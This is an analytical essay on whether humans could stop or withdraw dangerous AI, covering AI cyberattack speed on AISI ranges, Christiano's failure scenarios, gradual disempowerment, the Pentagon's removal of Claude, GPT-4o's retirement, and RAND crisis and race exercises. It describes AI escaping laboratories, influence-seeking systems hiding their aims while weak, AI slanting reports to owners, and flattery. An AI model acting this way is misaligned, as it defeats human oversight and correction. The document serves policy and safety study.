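Responding faster helps only if the time available does not shrink as quickly. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures how well models attack simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. One range, *The Last Ones*, involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

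AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range had taken five months to build. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 of computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

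AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Nobody was defending the network, so the results do not show how long a company with alert staff would hold out. Taking over a network also falls far short of escaping human control. The figures are still a useful rough guide to the speed of an attack. An hour-long response fits easily inside even the fastest run, provided a monitor notices the attack early, but a 72-hour report would arrive more than two days after the median run had finished.

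The pace is also hard to forecast. AISI tracks how long a hacking task, in human working time, the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then beat that trend too. Over the two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, tasks would become 8 times longer at the first rate and about 34 times longer at the second.

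Governments that want to keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation also have to act before the release of an open-weight model that has it. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes AISI tests in which open models performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, though on *The Last Ones* they were about seven months behind. In 2025 AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI cautions that the newer result does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability. If the lag holds, a government that sees a worrying ability in a closed model has perhaps four to seven months to prepare. That is enough time to fix software and rehearse a response, but not to pass a law like the AI Act.

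### Slow adoption as a source of time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the argument that AI is deployed too fast for institutions to respond. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between improving AI methods, building useful products, and spreading those products through society. The last stage is slow because people have to learn new skills and organisations have to change how they work. Factories had electric power for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades as well, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence.

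They also think headline figures exaggerate adoption. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If they are right, societies have time to find faults while AI still has limited responsibilities, which would weaken the Collingridge dilemma considerably.

Some of the 2026 evidence supports them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. That growth would be surprisingly slow if AI had already transformed the economy. The use of AI in medicine also looks much as they would predict. When Utah let an AI system issue new acne prescriptions in October, it limited the system to a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor has to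 approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review each decision up to the 500th (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). If the system makes mistakes, Utah should find out while the system has few patients.

Consumer agents have spread much faster. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada, about one person in 40, had set up accounts with Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that opening an account is not the same as relying on an agent every day, but an agent with access to somebody's email and money can do damage on the first day. Adoption inside AI companies is faster still. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices.

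The Hugging Face incident is a more basic problem for their argument, because the model mainly responsible did its damage without spreading through society. It had no customers, and OpenAI never meant to release it. Slow adoption gives people time to deal with harms that grow with use, such as a gradual loss of human influence, but little protection from a system that escapes from a laboratory. That protection depends on how well the company isolates the system and how quickly its staff react.

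Attackers can also adopt AI more easily than the organisations they attack. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that three months later software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

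The centre added that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour strengthening ordinary defences over restricting the technology. Organisations would have been much safer if they had taken basic precautions, which did not require understanding the latest models. But organisations change slowly, which delays these defences as well as the use of AI. An attacker with a cheap open-weight model does not face the same delay. A software company can publish a fix in a day, but a hospital may need months to test it and install it on machines that it cannot take out of service.

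## Would dependence on AI make withdrawal too costly?

Societies could come to depend on AI so heavily that people might decide against switching a system off, even if they had the legal power and technical means to do it. Similarly, a hospital that cannot spare a machine for a software update would find it much harder to give the machine up permanently.

Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected either a slow loss of human influence or a sudden breakdown after people had come to rely on AI, and he thought the slow loss could lead to the breakdown. He thought the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its makers, was probably wrong.

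### How people could lose the ability to correct course

The slow version starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that somebody can measure quickly. A program can try thousands of messages and learn which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It cannot learn in the same way whether Bob *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows when it has the right answer. Christiano's argument then runs roughly as follows:

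1. AI makes measurable goals, such as profits or low reported crime, much easier to reach.
2. Companies and governments hand it more decisions, because the results look good by those measures.
3. The measures come apart from what people wanted. A police force can reduce complaints by suppressing them, for example.
4. For a while, people notice and choose better measures. As the system grows more complicated, they need AI to do this job too, and that AI also works towards something measurable.
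5. Large attempts at reform eventually meet opposition from millions of automated systems, each pursuing its own simple goal.

Christiano expects many people to sense that something is wrong. But they will also be getting richer for a while, and experts will have good reasons to disagree about whether the world is going badly. A country that slows down will fall behind its rivals. People may never all agree that humanity is losing control.

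The sudden version also assumes that some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever scores well, and scoring well helps a system gain influence, so developers may not be able to tell a system that seeks influence from one that simply does its job. Christiano did not know how common such systems would be. While they are weak, they gain most by being useful and looking harmless. Some will fail in alarming ways, but people who fix small failures promptly may never see a medium-sized one, and so may never get a warning clear enough to justify what they would lose by relying on AI less.

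Society then reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano thinks this failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail under the strain, which exposes others to conditions they never met in training, and they fail too. The influence-seekers stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from controlling what is left. The failure could also happen without any visible destruction. A general gives an order that is not carried out, and the emergency response runs into the same problem.

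In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano separated two reasons people might be unable to turn back. He imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI could also stop them from trying. Only the first reason is dependence. People could depend on AI even if it had no plans of its own, as a city depends on its water supply.

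The 2019 argument fits badly with Christiano's recent forecasts. It assumes that AI spreads widely before anything goes badly wrong, and he wrote at the time that faster AI progress makes this less likely. If superintelligence arrives within a year or two, the first truly dangerous system may escape from a laboratory while most businesses could still manage without AI. Stopping it might still be very hard, but dependence on AI would not be the main reason.

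### When the economy, culture and the state stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why large institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Another is that institutions cannot function without human work, which is easy to overlook because every known society has depended on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI could remove this dependence in three parts of society, even if no AI seeks power.

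A company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. As AI takes over the work, people lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and that the share going to labour had stayed near 60% for over a century. People will also stop training for work that they expect AI to take, so the number who could take the work back if AI were withdrawn may start to fall before AI is good enough to do it.

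Ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful it could become. AI can write, spread and increasingly take in culture by itself, so a harmful belief might now survive the ruin of the communities that hold it. AI companions also offer patience and affection that other people often cannot, which gives users a personal reason to defend them.

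States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are often less responsive to their citizens, and profits from AI could have a similar effect in many more countries. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would no longer depend on their consent.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let one part of society check another, as when a government regulates a market, can also spread the problem. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and so weaken the laws and public attitudes that might have restrained them. Remedies can also move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it protects people who lose their wages but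 leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. They then have less to bargain with if it ignores their interests.

People might stay well off and see excellent economic growth while their wishes have less and less effect on what happens, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI activity would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some could not afford necessities. Either would make withdrawal harder, because removing the AI would cost more each year and the people who wanted it removed would be losing the power to insist on it through strikes, taxes and votes.

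This argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how quickly any of these steps would happen. Its weakest point is probably the move from "institutions need people less" to "people cannot stop this", since voters can pass laws long before their labour becomes worthless. Kulveit and colleagues suggest checking whether the process is under way by measuring, among other things, AI's share of economic output and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. These measures could show a gradual trend that a circuit breaker, which responds only to a sudden jump, would miss.

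### How certain would officials have to be?

A simple model shows how dependence could affect a decision to shut a system down. Suppose the system might cause harm *H*. Officials think that the danger is real with probability *p*, and that a shutdown would prevent the harm with probability *s*. The shutdown costs *C* whether or not they were right about the danger. On average it prevents *p × s × H* of harm, so it is worth ordering only if:

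*p × s × H > C*

Put another way, officials need *p* to be greater than *C ÷ (s × H)*. The table uses invented figures and a possible harm of $1 trillion:

| How far people depend on the system | Cost of shutdown (*C*) | Chance that shutdown works (*s*) | Break-even certainty (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few businesses use it | $20 billion | 90% | 2.2% |
| Much of the economy uses it | $200 billion | 80% | 25% |
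| Essential services run on it | $600 billion | 60% | 100% |

When only a few businesses use the system, officials should act on a fairly weak suspicion. Once essential services run on it, a shutdown only breaks even if officials are completely sure. Most of this change comes from the higher cost of a shutdown, since the certainty required in the last row would still be 67% if the chance of success stayed at 90%. But success also becomes less likely, because hospitals and utilities will win exemptions and everyone else will press for an early restart.

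Officials who wait for better evidence can find it harder to justify shutting down an AI system, even if the evidence points to greater danger. Suppose they first see a 5% chance that the system is dangerous, which is enough to justify a shutdown while few businesses use it. They decide to investigate, and two years later they put the chance at 20%. By then much of the economy uses the system, so a shutdown would be more disruptive, and justifying it would take a 25% chance of danger.

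Dependence should also raise *H*, because a system that runs essential services can usually do more damage than one that a few businesses use. If *H* doubles to $2 trillion in the last row, the break-even point falls from 100% to 50%. Dependence makes a shutdown harder to justify only if it raises the cost of stopping faster than it raises the danger of continuing. People who worry about dependence often assume that it does, but this will be true of only some systems.

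Dependence on AI would almost certainly not make withdrawal too costly for the worst dangers, such as human extinction. Extinction has no agreed price, but suppose preventing it is worth only $1,000 trillion, about eight years of the world's economic output. Officials should then order a shutdown that costs $1 trillion, including the disruption to essential services, if the danger is more than 0.1% likely. No government would do this, because it would mean shutting down hospitals and payments for hundreds of false alarms. Dependence therefore makes the right decision look absurd to anyone who expects the alarm to be false, as it usually would be.

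Whether withdrawal seems too costly also depends heavily on who is deciding. A company might bear the whole cost of withdrawing its product but only a twentieth of the harm if the product turned out to be dangerous. Even when few businesses use the product, the company would want to see a 44% chance of danger before withdrawing it, while the public would want it to act at 2.2%. Elected officials have a different problem, because voters would see the cost of a successful shutdown but not the disaster it prevented.

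### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

It is hard to know in advance how much harm a shutdown would do, and most of the people who could estimate it have an interest in the answer. In 2026 the Pentagon provided an unusually good test, although nobody there thought an AI had escaped control.

Anthropic's Claude was the first advanced AI model on the US military's classified networks. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Early in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the US normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon and its contractors had six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

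Many staff did not want to give up Claude. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) described some who were deliberately slow to replace it, and a chief information officer at one federal agency who planned to delay in the hope that the Pentagon and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Staff went back to doing some of Claude's work in Microsoft Excel. The software company Palantir had used Anthropic's tools to build parts of Maven, its system for intelligence and targeting, and would have to rebuild them. Joe Saunders, who runs a defence contractor, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

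According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products that US forces were using in operations in Iran. Scientific American explained that the switch is slow partly because engineers have to remove each connection to other software separately, any replacement must pass strict security reviews, and operators have spent months learning how Claude in particular tends to fail.

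The move took much less time than Saunders had suggested. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven had moved months earlier and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Michael had reason to make the change sound easy, and the frustrated users and contractors had reason to make it sound hard, but the early warnings still seem to have been too pessimistic.

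Legal doubts did not prevent it either. Vincent (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer and that an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September, by two votes to one. By October, when 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to rehear the case, most of the work had already moved.

In an emergency, though, six months would be far too long. It is about 280 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over AISI's hardest test network. The Pentagon could no doubt have cut Claude off in a day if it had believed the model was attacking it, but it would have lost those tools in the middle of a military operation. Staff might also have cooperated more readily if they had seen a danger. Several thought this order was a waste and expected somebody to reverse it.

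### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored the model within 24 hours after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Sam Altman admitted that it was a mistake to remove models so suddenly when people depended on them for their work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him as saying that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. Willison (2025) adds that the withdrawal affected only ChatGPT. Businesses that used the older models through OpenAI's programming interface kept access to them, so the pressure to restore GPT-4o came from people who used the chatbot.

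OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o went better. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. By then it had tried to give newer models some of the warmth that people missed, and according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, partly because they found the replacement cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI did not back down.

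OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August shows that a cost-benefit analysis can leave out the losses people mind most. A better model was available at once, so the economic loss must have been small, but many users felt that they had lost something like a friend. Advance notice and a more acceptable substitute solved most of the problem, but neither would be possible if a model were suddenly found to be dangerous. The episode does not show that OpenAI would restore a dangerous model because customers complained. It had withdrawn GPT-4o mainly to simplify its product, and keeping the model cost the company little. When an update earlier that year made the same model flatter users excessively, OpenAI quickly reversed the update.

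### Lost skills and a bad update

Both organisations replaced one AI system with another. If people had to do the work themselves, they might have become worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of four Polish clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. The clinics had begun to use AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

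If the doctors lost skill, a clinic that switched off its AI would do worse than before it bought the system. But lost skill may not explain the whole drop. The study was observational, and the clinics' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Examinations *with* AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier figure. Unless the AI made doctors worse while they were using it, something else had probably changed too, such as the mix of patients. The study is a reason to check for lost skill in other jobs, but it is much too small to show how common the problem is.

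The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows what can happen when many organisations lose the same software at once, although it involved no AI agents. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres relied on some of them. Technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and the insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

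The CrowdStrike outage supports Christiano's point that identical systems can fail together, and that the failure can spread to businesses that never chose the software. But it is poor evidence that society could not recover. Hospitals and airports fell back on paper, and within ten days CrowdStrike said about 99% of its software was running again. The broken computers also did not resist repair, whereas in Christiano's scenario the failed systems would compete with people for control. Technicians in that scenario might also have to use equipment that was failing in the same way.

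CrowdStrike's retention rate was 97% in the quarter after its July 2024 outage, even though customers had just seen how much harm its product could do. Some of those who stayed presumably judged that the protection was worth the risk, and others that changing supplier would be too much trouble. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason a customer had, and the same will be true of companies that keep a worrying AI model.

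### Dependence on one supplier is easier to escape

The Pentagon could give up Claude because it had ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind. If an organisation has several suppliers, it can replace one by switching to another, so a government can order a model offline on much weaker evidence than it would need if there were no substitute. A society could therefore depend on AI for nearly everything and still be able to withdraw any particular system.

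This reply works for a fault in one company's model, but not for a fault common to all of them, which is quite possible when leading developers train their models in similar ways. It also depends on the other suppliers having enough spare computing power to take on a large rival's customers at short notice. The Pentagon, a single customer, moved its work over months. If a leading developer suddenly had to withdraw its main model, millions of businesses would be looking for a replacement at once.

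Organisations can also keep some ability to work without AI. In the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill pointless, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars. It brought the lessons back in 2015 because of worries about cyberattacks. Clinics could likewise have doctors carry out some examinations without AI. In the model, a fallback that reduced the cost of a shutdown from $200 billion to $80 billion would lower the break-even certainty from 25% to 10%. But a fallback costs money every year and looks wasteful until somebody needs it. A company in a competitive market will be tempted to drop it, for the same reasons that Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to drop human oversight. Governments may have to require or pay for fallbacks as part of a wider investment in resilience.

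### Would the owners of AI lose control too?

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly accept that people's work could lose its value. They doubt that everyone would lose power as a result. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes whose author calls them very rough, answers the argument in each part of society:

- In the economy, people would lose their wages but would still own companies and other property. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners, who are human. If AI systems do earn something, governments can tax it heavily.
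- In culture, AI may produce nearly everything, but people with money still choose what to pay for. Those whom AI content harms will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are thriving.
- In government, a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI is aligned, it can warn them that they are about to lose control and help them reach an agreement to prevent it.

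On this view, the likelier danger is that a small group ends up with nearly all the power. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They also argue that people would have time to understand a slow problem and could use AI to help solve it. Waiting does give people more evidence, but acting may become harder over the same period, as it did for the officials who waited until they were 20% sure.

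The disagreement depends mainly on whether people who formally own or govern AI would control it. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its designers' wishes is not enough, because every system can do its task properly while the institution around it drifts away from what people need. Formal power can exist without real control. The British monarch still approves every law, but no monarch has refused one since 1708. A monarch who refused would face a Parliament with its own sources of power, whereas an owner whose AI is truthful and obedient faces no comparable opponent. The critics are therefore probably right that owners would keep control as long as alignment holds. But if the AI slants its reports to please the owners, they may not find out that alignment has failed.

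The critical notes also include an attempt at the opposing case, which their author found more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms adapt their models for customers. The products that sell best flatter people and play down bad news. People who profit from handing over control come to believe that doing so is right, while those who object use AI less and so fall behind. Everyone could still stop, but they gradually lose the desire to. A model based on costs and probabilities cannot capture this change because it is built on the assumption that the people deciding still want to prevent the harm.

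Even if owners keep their power, other people may not be able to withdraw from AI. If that power were extremely concentrated, the owners would bear most of the cost of a shutdown and could protect themselves from many of the harms that might justify one, such as unemployment or surveillance. Everyone else would have better reasons to want a shutdown but little power to order it. If an AI were escaping everyone's control, the owners would stand to lose everything too, so their interests would match the public's much more closely, provided they believed the warning.

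## Could rival governments and companies act together?

If an AI system escaped everyone's control, the US and Chinese governments would both want it stopped. They might still fail to cooperate, because each could mistake the incident for an attack by the other, or suspect that the other would use a joint shutdown to get ahead. They have never faced such an incident, so the evidence comes from crisis exercises, game theory and past dangers that rival countries shared.

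### The Robot Insurgency exercises

The closest thing to an experiment is a series of four exercises that RAND ran over two months from the spring of 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how 50 participants, in groups of 11 to 14, played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Each exercise lasted two hours and had two turns, set a week apart in the story.

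In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

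What participants recommended depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had done it, they considered it an act of war. They wanted to mobilise quickly to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

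Participants thought the United States could not both mobilise against China and cooperate with it. A government cannot easily ask Beijing to open its networks to a joint search while preparing for war in the Taiwan Strait. The whole response therefore depended on correctly identifying who was responsible. Wrongly blaming China would waste time and antagonise the country whose help the United States needed most.

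Participants also said that if they could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they would favour stronger preventive action, even if it was disruptive. That is worrying because officials would know least in the first hours, when they would also be most likely to blame the wrong country. OpenAI needed a day and the victim's cooperation to identify its own agents in the Hugging Face incident. In RAND's scenario, some of the evidence would be on a rival power's networks.

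Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would gain time without requiring the government to decide who the enemy was.

In the second turn of every run, participants said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing to be in place before the crisis began, and ways to deter China and others from exploiting American weakness. Both aims are reasonable, but they could conflict, because Chinese officials who saw American forces on alert might not believe a friendly message. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the phone network, so officials would need a separate,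 trusted means of communication. If an AI could forge messages between the two governments, even a few could do a great deal of harm.

The exercises are better evidence of what American officials would want than of what would happen. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercises could not show whether Beijing would respond. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior decision-makers, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. RAND also wrote the second turn beforehand and told participants for certain that a rogue AI was responsible, which real officials would find very hard to establish. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, but that was largely because the agents in the scenario had already spread around the world.

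RAND has since run related exercises on other crises. In one, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants had to respond to an AI-made virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior German, Dutch and French officials responded to criminals exploiting a government-backed model. The most relevant result comes from another exercise in the American series, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Participants who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Whether officials expect such an advantage may therefore matter as much as whom they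 blame.

### Forty-three simulated races

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, four teams compete to develop advanced AI. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Teams choose their actions at the same time and can keep some secret. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

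Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or cheat. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated, although the facilitator made cheating harder if the teams had put effort into verification. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Governments often tried to negotiate near the end, but by then they usually had too little time to find terms both sides could accept.

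In the games, the companies often told governments how important safety was, then neglected it as they neared the finish. The American companies deceived their government more often than the Chinese companies deceived theirs, because the players on the two Chinese teams tended to sit together and act as one. Governments usually initiated cooperation, either by nationalising a company or by forming a partnership with it.

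That last pattern seems likely to hold outside the game. A government can order all the rival companies under it to stop on the same day, so none falls behind by obeying. Several heads of AI companies have called for slower development, and a law would let them slow down without trusting one another. No authority above the United States and China could give them such an order.

Some games went well, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that this nearly always required coordination. Players had the best chances when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years and then agreed a treaty with strict verification. Pausing before AGI to check that the systems were safe also helped. Even then, a dice roll usually decided whether the AI was safe.

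These lessons should be treated with considerable caution. The three facilitators who drew them also designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and completed report forms existed for only 17 of the 43 games. The frequency of cheating is weak evidence about real governments, because the rules gave each team its own conditions for winning and a player may take a facilitator's private question about cheating as a hint. The fact that nobody delayed is harder to dismiss, because many players were well aware of AI safety concerns and some worked on them professionally, although players lose nothing in real life if the game's world ends.

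The two sets of exercises put players in different positions, which may explain why their results on whether rivals would cooperate seem to conflict. The Robot Insurgency participants wanted to work with China after learning that a common enemy was loose. The Intelligence Rising players were competing for something valuable, and the danger was only a possibility.

### When does racing beat restraint?

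RAND also has a simple mathematical model that explains why both reactions can be rational. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The model has four quantities:

- *A* is the value of coming first.
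- *B* is the value of coming second.
- *c* is the expected damage to each country if either of them races.
- *x* is a careful country's chance of coming first against a rival that races. It is below 50%. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance.

Suppose the rival is careful. A country that is also careful can expect *0.5A + 0.5B*. If it races instead, it can expect *(1 − x)A + xB − c*. Racing is better if:

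*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*

The left side is the average gain from racing, which is the increase in the country's chance of winning times the difference between winning and losing. If the rival races, the damage happens anyway, so *c* drops out and racing is always better. When the inequality holds, the countries are therefore in the prisoner's dilemma of the title: each races whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were careful.

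Say that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating a racing one. The average gain from racing is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table gives one country's expected result for a small and a large shared damage:

| Shared damage (*c*) | Both careful | It races, rival careful | It is careful, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 |
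| 40 | 60 | 44 | −4 | 20 |

When the damage is 10, a country does better to race whether its rival is careful (74 instead of 60) or races (50 instead of 26). Both countries therefore race and end up with 50 each, although they could have had 60 each by being careful. When the damage is 40, a country does better to be careful if its rival is careful, but to race if its rival races, because 20 is better than −4. Either mutual restraint or a mutual race can therefore last.

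Verification matters a great deal in the second case. Racing gains a country 24 whatever the rival does, but it adds 40 of damage only if the rival holds back. The country should hold back only if it is more than 60% sure (24 ÷ 40) that the rival is doing the same. Inspections that raised its confidence from 50% to 90% would change the right decision from racing to holding back, even with the same technology and the same damage.

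In the first case, inspections alone would achieve nothing, because a country would race even if it knew that its rival was being careful. The two sides would have to make winning less important. If the winner shared so much that coming second was worth 80 instead of 20, the gain from racing would fall from 24 to 6, which is less than the damage of 10. After years of running Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to see a guarantee of the loser's independence as critical, but they recognized that a winner with overwhelming power could break its promise.

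Governments may overestimate what they would gain by reaching AGI first. CNAS (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. Even if this is true, it would shrink *A − B* and make restraint easier only if leaders believed it; otherwise, they will race.

Governments can change course during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Each country can then punish a cheater by racing in later rounds. This makes restraint easier to maintain if AGI is probably far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If AGI is likely to arrive in the next round, there may be no later round for punishment. The threat of punishment would therefore be weak on Christiano's timeline of a few years, and it also depends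 on countries being able to detect cheating.

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that both countries see the same risk. If one government puts the damage at 40 and the other at 10, the second will race, and the first will then have to race too. The model also assumes that the damage is the same whether one country races or both do. Another RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

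A joint shutdown after a loss of control would create much the same problem. Suppose the United States and China agreed to switch off their large data centres for a month to starve a rogue AI of computing power. A country that secretly kept some running would get a month ahead, but if copies of the AI were in those data centres, the shutdown would fail for both. The two countries would have more reason to cooperate than in an ordinary race, because the shared damage would be far larger. But neither government could set up inspections in a few days, so each would have to rely on existing arrangements to decide how far to trust the other.

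### Threatening sabotage

One proposal would use rivalry to restrain the race. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) described what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. They named it after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

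They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival either way. If the rival kept control of it, the rival could dominate everyone else, and if the rival lost control, the AI would endanger everyone. A great power would therefore disable the project first, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or, in the extreme case, by destroying the facilities. Since every government would expect this response, none would try to build a superintelligence alone.

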